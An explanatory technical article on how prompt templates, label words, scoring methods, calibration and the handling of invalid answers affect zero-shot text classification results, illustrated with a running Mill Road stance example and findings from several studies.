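# How model-written prompts and fixed answer formats affect zero-shot classification results

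## How a language model is tested as a zero-shot classifier

In zero-shot classification, a language model sorts texts into categories using only written instructions, with no solved examples in the prompt. Researchers use it to label the sentiment of reviews, the topic of news stories or the stance of political posts, and benchmark builders use it to compare models. It costs little because nobody has to train a model for the task. To test a model, researchers describe the task, list the permitted labels, send each text to the model and compare its answers with labels that people assigned beforehand.

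Researchers often have a language model help write the prompt for this procedure, and they often restrict the answer to a fixed label or format instead of letting the model answer in its own words. Either practice could bias the scores. Following a single text from the task definition to the score helps show where a bias might enter.

### From a post to a prompt

Suppose a town council proposes closing Mill Road to cars on Saturdays, and a researcher wants to know how residents reacted. One post reads, "Mill Road without cars on Saturdays? About time. My shop will cope." Human annotators, following a codebook (written rules for assigning labels), marked it "support" rather than "oppose" or "neutral". These three labels make up the label space, the set of valid answers.

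The post reaches the model inside a prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds every input. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Sentiment Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, used a layout that is still a good specimen of the standard one. They tested four language models on 26 datasets and wanted prompts that were simple and much alike across tasks, not tailored to any one model. Each zero-shot template had a task name, a task definition and an output format. The definition drew on the dataset's annotation guidelines and contained the list of labels. Adapted to Mill Road, their stance template would look like this:

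> Please perform Stance Detection (road closure) task. Given the post, choose the author's stance towards closing Mill Road from ['support', 'oppose', 'neutral']. Return label only without any other text. Post: [text] Label:

The original version, for tweets about targets such as abortion and climate change, offered "against", "favor" and "none". "Neutral" may not be the right replacement for "none", because a post about parking fees takes no stance on the closure at all. Every template involves small decisions like this.

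In *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, Törnberg (2024) recommends that social scientists use a similar structure, with context first, then the question, then constraints on the output. His example prompt tells the model to act as an expert annotator looking for election misinformation on Twitter. It requests an answer in JSON, a text format with named fields, containing "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain" and a short justification. Törnberg favours an option for uncertainty because it reduces arbitrary answers. However, this option adds a label, and if the human annotators didn't have it, every "Uncertain" will count as an error.

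### Four ways of obtaining a label

A language model works by assigning a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Label-probability scoring uses those numbers directly and generates no text. With $Y$ as the label space, the predicted label is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in Y} \; p(y \mid \text{prompt}).$$

If "support" has probability 0.41, "oppose" 0.22 and "neutral" 0.09, the prediction is "support". The prediction is the same if the values are 0.00041, 0.00022 and 0.00009, with nearly all the probability on words that are not labels. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) warn that some decisions may be close to random because the comparison ignores how large the probabilities are.

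The probability of a label longer than one token is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, describes scoring a single letter, as in a multiple-choice test, as much simpler. According to the same book, probability scoring is more common for models fresh from pretraining, which lack the question-and-answer format. For models with further training, evaluators usually compare the generated text with the correct answer.

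The usual way to make that comparison is string matching, in which a program searches the model's answer for the labels. Pecher and colleagues assigned a label only if exactly one of the permitted labels occurred in the answer as a separate word. An answer with no label, or more than one, counted as a failure. Under that rule, "Support." is accepted. "The author supports the closure" fails because "supports" is a different word from "support", and "Support rather than neutral" fails because it contains two labels. Other studies are stricter. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) required an exact match between answer and label on their BIG-bench tasks, a choice they called somewhat strict but fair.

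Models do not always follow the instruction "Return label only", so compliance, the share of outputs that follow the requested format and use a permitted label, can fall below 100 per cent. Constrained decoding prevents this by blocking, at each step of generation, every token that would break the permitted format. For the Mill Road post, the first token must therefore be one that begins "support", "oppose" or "neutral". If each label is a single token and the software always picks the most probable permitted token, the result is identical to label-probability scoring, because blocking the other tokens does not change which label ranks highest. With longer outputs the two methods are no longer equivalent, and blocking tokens can distort the model's distribution over whole answers.

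In the remaining method, the model answers freely, and a second language model, called a judge model, decides whether the answer matches the human label. A competent judge would accept "The author supports the closure". But any errors the judge makes affect the score, and a judge and a string-matching rule can score the same answer differently. Pecher and colleagues decided against using a judge because it might introduce further biases. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators who use a judge to validate it against human judgements on a representative sample. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union.

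### Accuracy, and what a bias is measured against

Once every text has a predicted label, the score follows. For model $m$ under template $t$, with $n$ texts and human labels $y_i$, accuracy is

$$A(m,t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_i(m,t) = y_i\right],$$

the share of texts on which the predicted label equals the human one. An answer without a valid label counts as wrong. If the model gives 90 valid answers to 100 posts and 81 of them are right, $A(m,t)$ is 0.81. Dropping the ten invalid answers would lift the figure to 0.90 without one better judgement. The notation also takes the method of obtaining labels as given, so a comparison of two templates has to hold that method fixed.

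Accuracy can mislead when one category is much more common than the others. Törnberg gives the example of a dataset in which one category makes up 90 per cent of the texts, so a model that always answers with that category scores 90 per cent. For stance, Zhang and colleagues reported F1, which combines precision (the share of texts given a label that were labelled correctly) with recall (the share of texts that should get a label that do get it). They averaged F1 over "favor" and "against", leaving out "none". Everything below applies equally to F1.

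Now suppose two templates give 0.81 and 0.74. The gap is evidence of prompt sensitivity, a change in scores when the template changes and the task does not. It is not yet evidence of bias, because nothing so far says which number is wrong. To call a score biased one needs a target quantity, the value that the score was supposed to estimate. Mizrahi and colleagues propose two candidates that suit the purpose. Written in the notation used here, with $\mathcal{T}$ as a set of reasonable templates for the task, they are the average and the maximum:

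$$\bar{A}(m) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} A(m,t), \qquad A^{*}(m) = \max_{t \in \mathcal{T}} A(m,t).$$

The average is useful to a developer reporting how well a new model handles varied wording. Someone building one application around a single template can use the maximum instead, if they are able to search for a good template. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for Italian, uses both measures and also finds the best score each prompt reaches across models.

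The same template can overstate a model's average score across templates and understate its maximum. Mizrahi and colleagues tested Falcon-Instruct-7b, a small open model, on picking which of two words rhymes with a third. It scored 0.74 under its best template but averaged only 0.17 over all of them. Guessing would give about 0.5, so under many templates the model presumably produced nothing that the scoring script could accept. A template that scored 0.40 would overstate the average by 0.23 and understate the maximum by 0.34. The biases of all templates in the set cancel out when measured against the average, but none can be upward when measured against the maximum.

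Both targets depend on which templates are in $\mathcal{T}$, and which templates count as "reasonable" is a judgement. Trying more templates can also raise the maximum but never lower it, and it rises partly through luck with the particular test items. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore advise developers to confirm the best-scoring template on fresh samples.

It can also be unclear which texts an accuracy figure covers. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 report from the American standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the fixed set of questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The same reported percentage can refer to either, but it is more uncertain as a measure of generalized accuracy. In the Mill Road case, a researcher could be asking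 about these 100 posts or about residents' posts in general, under this template or under any sensible one.

The purpose of the test also determines whether every model should get the same prompt. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants scoring criteria held constant in all comparisons, but not necessarily the prompt. An evaluator measuring what a model can do may need to adapt the prompt to that model, since results from a prompt that works badly on it reveal little about its capabilities.

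### Four effects that people call bias

The simplest effect of a prompt-writing method or answer restriction is to raise or lower accuracy relative to the target. When Mizrahi and colleagues tested four OpenAI models, the models scored higher with the benchmark's original instructions than their estimated average over paraphrases in 72.5 per cent of cases. The original score therefore usually overstated a model's typical performance.

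If a new template lowers every model's score by five points, their ranking stays the same. The ranking changes when the template affects models differently, and these differences can be large. On one task in the same study, the model T0pp ranked first under one paraphrase and ninth under another. For a buyer choosing between models, changes in ranking matter more than the level of any score.

Accuracy can also stay the same while the label distribution changes. Suppose that of 100 Mill Road posts, 40 support the closure, 40 oppose it and 20 are neutral. Under one template, the model labels ten supporters as opponents and ten opponents as supporters. Under another, it labels those same twenty posts "neutral". Accuracy is 80 per cent both times, but the researcher reports that 20 per cent of residents are neutral in the first case and 40 per cent in the second. Models are biased towards particular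 label words regardless of the input. One correction method that Pecher and colleagues tried measures this bias by sending the template with an empty string in place of the text.

Finally, a change in wording can shift scores in no consistent direction. Mizrahi and colleagues report that changing "excludes" to "lacks" in an instruction lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46. Such variance makes any single result unreliable. Averaging over many templates reduces the variance, but it does not reduce a bias that all the templates share, for example because one model drafted them all or because they all force a label where a person would have hesitated.

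### Drafting, paraphrasing and optimising

A template counts as model-assisted if a language model wrote any part of it. One form of assistance is drafting, in which the researcher describes the task and the model writes the template. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 write five extra prompts per task this way to see how much ChatGPT's results varied. They thought this might also reduce the bias of prompts written by hand. Scores for plain sentiment classification mostly stayed close together, with some outliers, while scores for tasks that required structured output varied much more.

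Paraphrasing starts from an existing template. Mizrahi and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo to rewrite the original instructions, producing on average more than 200 variants for each task, and checked the variants by hand. About 90 per cent were correct for one benchmark and 84 per cent for another, though including the faulty ones barely changed the model rankings. When Pecher and colleagues could not find ten templates that differed enough, they had GPT-4o write more from existing examples, and discarded those that strayed too far from the examples or copied them too closely. A paraphrase keeps the original's label list and most of its task definition, so the model writing it has less room to redefine the task than when it drafts a new template.

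Optimising a prompt requires labelled data. A program tries candidate templates on texts with known answers, keeps the ones that score well, and may have a model rewrite them based on their errors. The finished prompt contains no solved examples, so it is still zero-shot by the usual definition, even though labelled examples determined its wording. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) criticised the same practice in few-shot learning, where the prompt contains a handful of solved examples. Earlier studies had presented their results as needing only a few examples, but had used many more to choose their prompts. When Perez and colleagues chose prompts using only the five examples the model was allowed to see, those prompts scored 5 to 7 percentage points below the best ones, which earlier practice would have picked using held-out data.

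Choosing a prompt raised accuracy by at least five points in that experiment, even though it is arguably a very weak form of training. There were at most 16 candidates per relation, and a choice among 16 conveys at most four bits of information from the labels. An optimiser that rewrites instructions can convey far more. After seeing the Mill Road post misclassified, for example, it might add the line "treat 'about time' as a sign of support", which is effectively a solved example in a different layout.

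Drafting a prompt is not fully separate from optimising it either. Zhang and colleagues optionally gave GPT-4 a few inputs with their correct outputs while it drafted, so some labelled data may have influenced prompts that contained no labelled examples.

Using separate data for tuning and testing solves part of the problem. Törnberg calls it unacceptable to improve a prompt on the validation data. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science allows a language model to optimise the prompt, but only on items that are not in the final test. The score is then a fair estimate of how the tuned template performs, but not of how the model would have performed for a researcher who had no labels. Perez and colleagues argue that tuned few-shot methods should be compared with ordinary supervised classifiers that get the same total number of labelled examples, and the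 same comparison makes sense for a "zero-shot" prompt tuned on 500 labelled posts.

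## Bare prompts and prompts that define the task and its labels

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) did much to draw attention to prompt sensitivity with *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They kept the wording of each prompt and changed only its colons, line breaks, spacing, capitalization or option numbering. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning.

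That figure was extreme even at the time, and it is a few-shot result on a model that newer ones have long since replaced. Across 53 tasks, with ten random formats per task, the median gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points. GPT-3.5, the only commercial model in the study, had a median gap of 6.4 points over 320 formats, though the gap reached 56 points on one task. LLaMA-2-70B, an open model, had a median gap of 17.1 points over the same number of formats.

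Which format did better depended on the scoring method and the model. On a task of sorting passages into four types of stereotype, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4 to 83 per cent under label-probability scoring. When Sclar and colleagues instead checked whether the generated answer began with the correct label, the format with colons did better, by 61 per cent to 33. If one format beat another on one model, it also did so on a second model only 56 to 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

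Every prompt in that study began with a written instruction for the task, so missing instructions cannot explain the swings. But many other studies of prompt sensitivity used far barer prompts, and they may have mainly measured the effect of leaving information out.

### Ten bare templates against ten full ones

Pecher and colleagues tested this explanation. They call a prompt underspecified if it omits the task instruction, the permitted labels or both. Researchers often borrow such prompts from the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, where they were meant to make the model continue a text rather than follow an instruction. One bare template for film reviews gives the review followed by "All in all, the film was". The model should continue with "positive" or "negative", although neither word appears in the prompt. The full templates ask for the sentiment of the sentence, name the two options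 and end with "Sentiment:".

In multiple-choice tasks, even a bare template shows the lettered options, so it implies the labels. A bare template may end with "I think it is", whereas a full template includes an instruction to answer with only the letter of the correct option.

Pecher and colleagues used ten bare and ten full templates per dataset. Three datasets were for text classification: SST2 (film reviews, two labels), AG News (news topics, four labels) and ISEAR (descriptions of emotional experiences, seven labels). The other four were multiple-choice: MMLU, the easy and hard parts of ARC, and CommonsenseQA. They ran five models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, three from the LLaMA family plus Qwen-3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. They tested each model in a base version, which has only been pretrained, and an instruction-tuned version, which has been trained further to follow requests. They scored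 every combination twice, by label probability and by string matching on generated text.

On the multiple-choice tasks, accuracy varied by 20 to 30 per cent across the bare templates and by only 2 to 3 per cent across the full ones. Average accuracy was only about 3 per cent higher with the full templates. A researcher with a good bare template would therefore have lost little, but the risk of picking a bad one was serious.

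The results for text classification were less consistent. Under label-probability scoring, full templates did worse than bare ones on AG News for all models. They also did worse on all three text datasets for LLaMA-3.2-3B, a small model, and LLaMA-2-13B, an old one. In several of these cases, results with full templates also varied more. Most of these worse results came from base versions, and Pecher and colleagues suggest that small or old models perform poorly with long instructions. With instruction tuning, solved examples or calibration, full templates almost always did better than bare ones, except on AG News.

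They do not settle on an explanation for the AG News result, but mention that test data may have leaked into training. A mistake in one template may have contributed. One of the ten full AG News templates puts "Topic:" before the article as well as before the answer. If this reduced a model's score on that template from 80 per cent to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, the average over the ten templates would fall by 5.5 points.

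Under string matching, full templates scored clearly higher than bare ones, which often scored below chance. This was almost inevitable, because string matching rejects correct answers that don't use the expected label. For example, completing "All in all, the film was" with "a delight from start to finish" is correct for a positive review, but the scoring script marks it wrong.

### When almost no probability falls on the labels

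Label-probability scoring avoids such failures because it always returns a label. But Pecher and colleagues found that with bare prompts, the label words had probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-31}$, and the most probable tokens were unrelated to the task.

Suppose a bare template follows the Mill Road post with "All in all, the closure is". Likely continuations are "a", "good" and "overdue", while "support" and "oppose" hardly fit the grammar. If "support" is still three times as probable as "oppose", the difference might reflect the post, but it might equally reflect that "support" is a more common word or fits slightly less badly after "is". A different template changes the grammar and therefore the ratio, so the prediction can change even though the post is the same.

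LLaMA-3.2-3B did well on the film reviews even though its label probabilities were very low, so the ratio between two tiny probabilities can still carry information about the text. Pecher and colleagues therefore go somewhat too far when they describe decisions based on such low probabilities as more or less random. However, it is impossible to tell from the score alone whether the ratio is informative.

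They also compared label probability with accuracy across prompts. The correlation was 0.757 for LLaMA-3.1-8B, 0.532 for LLaMA-3.2-3B and 0.337 for LLaMA-2-13B. Squaring these figures shows that 57 per cent of the variation in accuracy goes along with label probability for the first model, but only 11 per cent for the last. Researchers can compute label probabilities without labelled data, which makes them an attractive warning sign, but a weak one for some models.

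Some of the missing probability may have gone to correct answers worded differently. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Surface Form Competition* that different ways of writing the same answer compete for a fixed total of probability. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada", but it ranked "Canada" first when "USA" was replaced with "U.S. of A." That spelling is rare, and most of the probability for the country was on spellings that were not among the options.

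Synonyms cannot always change the result, and Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when they can. Let $\hat{y}$ be the most probable label and $y_2$ the runner-up. Competition between synonyms cannot change the prediction if

$$1 - \sum_{y \in Y} p(y \mid \text{prompt}) \;<\; p(\hat{y} \mid \text{prompt}) - p(y_2 \mid \text{prompt}).$$

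The left side is all the probability outside the label space. When the inequality holds, that probability would not close the gap between the top two labels even if all of it belonged to synonyms of the runner-up. In the Mill Road example, "support" had 0.41, "oppose" 0.22 and "neutral" 0.09. That leaves 0.28 for other words, which is more than the 0.19 gap between the top two labels, so "against" and "opposed" could together hold enough probability to reverse the prediction. When label probabilities are around one in a hundred thousand, nearly all the probability lies outside the label space and the bound cannot rule out a reversal.

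Listing the options in the prompt can make a model more likely to answer with one of them without making its answers more accurate. When Wiegreffe and colleagues showed models the options from MMLU without the question, the options' total probability rose from 0 to 67 per cent on average, but accuracy stayed between 24 and 30 per cent, near the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Adding the question then raised accuracy by about 12 points and the options' total probability by only 3.

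Two base models, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, were most accurate when the prompt omitted the answer options, and their accuracy tended to fall as the probability they gave those options rose. For the instruction-tuned FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, accuracy and that probability had a strong positive correlation. These models are old, but the split matches the one in Pecher and colleagues' data, where full templates mostly failed with base versions. High label probability is therefore a sign of a good prompt only in models that benefit from seeing the labels.

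### Correcting for a model's default answer

If a template favours one label before the model has read anything, one can measure that preference and divide it out. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, called this contextual calibration. The procedure runs the template once with an empty or meaningless input, such as "N/A", and records the label probabilities, rescaled to sum to one. It then divides the probabilities for each real text by these values:

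$$\tilde{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x) \,/\, p(y \mid \text{empty})}{\sum_{y' \in Y} p(y' \mid x) \,/\, p(y' \mid \text{empty})}.$$

Suppose a model gives "positive" 0.7 and "negative" 0.3 on an empty input, and 0.6 and 0.4 on a real review. Without calibration, the model labels the review positive. Calibration divides the review's probabilities by those for the empty input, which gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.857 for "positive" and 0.4/0.3 = 1.333 for "negative". Dividing each by their sum, 2.190, gives calibrated probabilities of about 0.39 and 0.61. The label changes to "negative" because "positive" is less likely with the review than with the empty input. With two labels, calibration here is equivalent to raising the threshold for "positive" from 0.5 to 0.7.

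Without solved examples in the prompt, one source of such preferences is the frequency of the label words. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3 sort encyclopedia entries into 14 equally common topics, it predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist". Calibration raised the zero-shot accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model on this task from 22.0 to 59.7 per cent, and on AG News from 43.9 to 73.9. The gain was 4 points on film reviews, and there was none on one textual entailment dataset, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Holtzman and colleagues used a closely related correction for synonyms, dividing each answer's probability by its probability after a short generic phrase such as "because", so that rare answers are no longer at a disadvantage.

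Both corrections depend on the choice of baseline. In a zero-shot test on AG News, Zhao and colleagues obtained accuracies from 57.3 to 66.5 per cent with different meaningless inputs, against 48.5 per cent without calibration. A supposedly empty input can also have content. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. Replacing both the question and the sentence with "N/A" makes them identical, so the model leans towards "entailment". Dividing by this baseline then penalises "entailment" on real pairs.

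Stance labels raise a similar difficulty. Calibration assumes that an empty input should get equal probability for every label, but a blank post about Mill Road takes no stance, so "neutral" is arguably the right answer. Suppose the model gives a blank post 0.8 for "neutral" and 0.1 for each of the other two labels, and gives a truly neutral post 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15. Dividing the second set of probabilities by the first gives 0.875 for "neutral" and 1.5 for each of the others, so the neutral post is no longer classified as neutral, and the researcher would overstate how divided the town is.

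In Pecher and colleagues' experiment, calibration helped about as much as putting two solved examples per label into the prompt, though less consistently. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, calibration did up to 1.5 per cent better than the examples on film reviews and 8 per cent worse on AG News. Using both together added little, which suggests that they correct the same problem. Unlike calibration, solved examples work with models whose probabilities the user cannot see, but the test is then no longer zero-shot.

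Calibration can only rescale the model's output. To see whether bare prompts also affect earlier stages, Pecher and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each layer's activations to predict the correct label. With bare prompts, the classifiers were about as accurate as with full prompts on film reviews and news topics, less accurate on emotions, and about 10 per cent less accurate on the multiple-choice tasks.

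The small difference on film reviews is hard to interpret, because a classifier trained on thousands of labelled reviews can learn sentiment from any activations that preserve the words, even if the model had not already classified the review. The multiple-choice result is more informative because it shows that a bare prompt left less recoverable information about the correct answer in the activations. Adjusting the final probabilities cannot restore that information.

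### The choice of label words

A full template must name its labels, and researchers usually take the names from the dataset. Li, Zhao and Scarton (2024), in *Label Set Optimization via Activation Distribution Kurtosis for Zero-Shot Classification*, tested how much the choice of names affects classification results. Their template stated the task, gave the number of options and listed them. They replaced the labels with synonyms, for example changing "for" and "against" to "endorse" and "reject", and tried between 31 and 248 label sets on each of nine stance datasets. The table gives four of their results as macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label, weighted equally.

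| Model | Texts | Worst label set | Dataset's own labels | Best label set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-xl | tweets (semeval) | 0.166 | 0.467 | 0.706 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | debate arguments (perspectrum) | 0.376 | 0.809 | 0.909 |
| Llama 3 8B | news headlines (emergent) | 0.387 | 0.467 | 0.740 |
| Llama 3 8B | online debates (scd) | 0.639 | 0.709 | 0.759 |

The best and worst scores differed by more than 0.1 for every model and dataset. Invalid answers cannot explain this, because the models replied with one of the listed options more than 95 per cent of the time. Some label sets lowered the score and also skewed a model's predictions towards one label. Flan-T5 tended to label every tweet as supportive when the options were "support", "deny" and "neither", and Llama 3 predicted "con" far too often on the headlines when they were "pro", "con" and "neutral".

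A researcher would typically see less variation than the extremes suggest, because the worst of 93 label sets is bound to score poorly. The variances that Li and colleagues report correspond to standard deviations of roughly 0.03 to 0.11. Some of this variation is also legitimate, because a new label may slightly redefine the category. "Deny" is stronger than "against", and a headline can be "observing" a claim without being "neutral" about it.

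Changing the order of the labels had a smaller average effect, between 0.01 and 0.04 for Flan-T5 but up to 0.16 for Llama 3.1. Using longer labels, such as "agree with the claim" instead of "agree", made little difference on average.

To choose labels without annotated data, Li and colleagues proposed a method called LOADS. For each candidate label set it runs the model on about 100 unlabelled texts and measures the kurtosis of the activations in the last layer's feed-forward network. Kurtosis is high when a few neurons have extreme values:

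$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(N-\mu)^4\right]}{\left(\mathbb{E}\left[(N-\mu)^2\right]\right)^2},$$

where $N$ stands for the activations and $\mu$ for their mean. LOADS picks the label set with the lowest value, because low kurtosis tended to go with high F1. The tendency was modest and did not hold everywhere.

In tests on new data, the labels chosen with LOADS raised Llama 3's score from 0.55 to 0.77 on one debate dataset, and they also beat the original labels in most other comparisons. But Flan-T5-xxl's score fell from 0.78 to 0.69 on a fact-checking dataset and from 0.92 to 0.77 on AG News, whose original labels were in its instruction-tuning data.

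The best labels depended more on the model than on the dataset. The method chose "endorse" and "deny" for Llama 3 on all the stance datasets, but it often chose different words for other models. Comparing models under one fixed set of labels may therefore favour whichever model those labels suit.

### How much a full definition removes

Variation on Pecher and colleagues' multiple-choice tasks fell by about nine-tenths, from 20–30 per cent with the bare templates to 2–3 per cent with the full ones. That is probably an upper estimate of the definitions' effect, because the full templates are also more alike. All ten end with "Answer:", but only two of the ten bare ones do. The rest stop after the options or end with phrases such as "Everything points to". GPT-4o wrote some of the full templates from existing examples. Adding "Answer:" to every bare template would have shown how much of the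 improvement came from the shared ending. For text classification, the experiment added the instruction and the label list together, so the results don't show which of them helped.

Explaining the labels does not remove the remaining sensitivity either. Li and colleagues added a sentence explaining each label, such as an instruction to answer with the positive label if the text supports the claim. On the news headlines, these explanations raised Llama 3's worst result from 0.39 to 0.56, still well below the 0.74 that the best label set reached without them. On the same headlines, they lowered Flan-T5-xl's worst result from 0.49 to 0.38.

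Sclar and colleagues found formatting effects even with full instructions, and Mizrahi and colleagues, who also used full instructions, found reversals when they replaced single words. Pecher and colleagues acknowledge that other studies with well-specified prompts still report large effects. Their own templates reworded whole prompts, so their results do not show whether a full definition reduces the effect of a small formatting change, such as an extra colon.

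There is still a good case for using full definitions with instruction-tuned models, which most researchers now use. The case is weak for small base models, so researchers using those should try both kinds of template. The effects may differ in size in today's largest models, since neither Pecher and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested models above 13 billion parameters.

An experiment can vary the amount of information in a prompt separately from its wording. Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, did this with codebooks from experimental economics. They first changed how much of the codebook the prompt contained, and then changed the wording and format.

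## Answering from a fixed list and answering freely

Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025), in *What's in a Prompt?*, also varied parts of the prompt separately, including the form of the answer. They gave four social science annotation tasks to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM2 and Falcon7b, a small open model. Each prompt either defined the labels or didn't, and asked for either a label or a numerical score for every label. Some prompts also asked for an explanation, and each prompt had a full and a concise version.

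The toxicity task used two labels for 3,480 social media comments, and the sentiment task used five, from "very negative" to "very positive", for 2,210 film reviews. In the rumour stance task, the model classified one tweet as supporting, denying, querying or merely commenting on another. In the news frame task, it sorted headlines about gun violence into nine categories, such as "gun rights" and "public opinion".

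### Labels and numerical scores

Content moderators might prefer scores to labels, because they could then set a stricter or looser threshold for removing comments. But asking for scores reduced both compliance and accuracy for all the models, according to the published summary. The first version of the study, *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues, 2024), covered only the three older models and found some exceptions. The table gives its average percentages for two of those models, with labels before the arrow and scores after it. Atreja and colleagues calculated accuracy on valid answers only. The last column is that accuracy multiplied by compliance.

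| Model and task | Compliance | Accuracy, valid answers | Accuracy, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, toxicity | 99.9 → 99.7 | 74.0 → 68.6 | 73.9 → 68.4 |
| GPT-3.5, sentiment | 100.0 → 98.1 | 46.4 → 35.9 | 46.4 → 35.2 |
| GPT-3.5, rumour stance | 100.0 → 99.6 | 69.9 → 53.4 | 69.9 → 53.2 |
| GPT-3.5, news frames | 99.9 → 88.4 | 67.5 → 53.3 | 67.4 → 47.1 |
| PaLM2, toxicity | 99.6 → 99.7 | 85.1 → 78.8 | 84.7 → 78.5 |
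| PaLM2, sentiment | 77.0 → 92.6 | 57.5 → 49.7 | 44.3 → 46.0 |
| PaLM2, rumour stance | 97.4 → 74.0 | 67.4 → 53.2 | 65.7 → 39.4 |
| PaLM2, news frames | 19.1 → 22.1 | 63.6 → 61.2 | 12.1 → 13.5 |

Among valid answers, these two models were between 2 and 16 points less accurate when they gave scores. But on sentiment, PaLM2 gave valid answers more often with scores, because it was less likely to use a coarse label such as "negative" that wasn't on the list. When all answers are counted, it did slightly better with scores.

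Falcon7b often failed to follow the scoring instructions. Its compliance fell from 83 to 41 per cent on sentiment, from 72 to 17 on rumour stance and from 83 to 19 on news frames. Its accuracy on toxicity rose from 18 to 38 per cent, but from a poor starting point. When it gave labels, it called nearly every comment toxic, while human annotators had marked only 17 per cent as toxic.

The rumour stance results also need caution because about 84 per cent of the tweet pairs had the label "comment". Always answering "comment" would score higher than every average in the table for that task, so a 16-point loss may mainly mean that the model chose "comment" less often.

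The other choices had mixed effects. Adding definitions raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on news frames from 53 to 68 per cent and its compliance from 90 to 99 per cent. But it lowered compliance for PaLM2 on rumour stance (from 91 to 81 per cent) and for Falcon7b on news frames (from 65 to 38 per cent), possibly because the longer instructions were harder to follow.

GPT-3 wrote the concise prompts by shortening the full prompts by about half, and the researchers checked that no information was missing. Accuracy on toxicity fell by 4 to 8 points for the three models, while accuracy on sentiment rose by 3 to 4. Since GPT-3 changed both the wording and the length of the prompts, these results can't separate the effect of a model's wording from the effect of length.

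### What to do with invalid answers

Human readers can make sense of some invalid answers. For one pair of tweets, GPT-3.5 gave "Question" 90 per cent and "Comment" 10 per cent. The script rejected this, presumably because it expected decimals, but the intended label is clear. When PaLM2 answered "negative" on the sentiment task, a reader could rule out three of the five labels but couldn't choose between "very negative" and "somewhat negative". A reader couldn't infer the tweet's stance at all from Falcon7b's answer "Mike Pence is a hypocrite".

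Suppose a model labels 100 Mill Road posts, gives 80 valid answers and gets 68 of them right. Its accuracy is 68/80, or 85 per cent, on valid answers and 68/100, or 68 per cent, on all answers. If someone could work out the intended label for each of the 20 invalid answers, between none and all of them would turn out to be right. With $n$ texts, $v$ valid answers and $c$ correct ones, accuracy after that work must satisfy

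$$\frac{c}{n} \;\le\; A_{\text{resolved}} \;\le\; \frac{c + (n - v)}{n},$$

which gives a range from 68 to 88 per cent. The figure of 85 per cent is within this range, but it would be the right estimate only if 17 of the 20 invalid answers were correct underneath. That is optimistic if the model tends to break the format on difficult posts.

How invalid answers are counted can also change which model ranks higher. Suppose a second model gives 100 valid answers, of which 80 are right. The first model leads by 85% to 80% if invalid answers are excluded, but trails by 68% to 80% if they count as errors. The first model may have classified anywhere from 68 to 88 posts correctly, so nobody can tell which model did better without reading the 20 invalid answers.

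Adding definitions to the news frames prompts raised PaLM2's accuracy on valid answers from 62 to 76 per cent. But the model refused so often that only 0.73 per cent of its answers were valid, or 76 out of 10,408, and 58 of those were correct. Its accuracy across all answers fell from 25 per cent to about half of one per cent. Atreja and colleagues mention the tiny sample in a footnote but still list the result as a gain from definitions.

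How a study should calculate accuracy depends on what happens to invalid answers in practice. If a program discards them, they are failures, and accuracy should be calculated over all texts. If a person labels those texts by hand, accuracy on valid answers is useful, provided the study also reports how many texts received invalid answers.

Current models rarely produce invalid answers on simple tasks. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Llama 4, to label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. Only one of 756,000 responses was unusable. But both questions had just two possible answers, and GPT-3.5 already complied more than 99 per cent of the time on its two-label task. Long label lists and topics that provoke refusals are harder tests.

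### Valid answers whose labels shift

High compliance doesn't guarantee a stable distribution of labels. When Atreja and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to explain its sentiment labels, it labelled 54 per cent of the reviews "neutral", compared with 20 per cent without explanations and about 18 per cent for human annotators. Accuracy fell from 46 to 36 per cent, while compliance stayed above 98 per cent. A researcher who asked for explanations to make the labels easier to check would have wrongly concluded that most reviewers had no clear opinion of the film.

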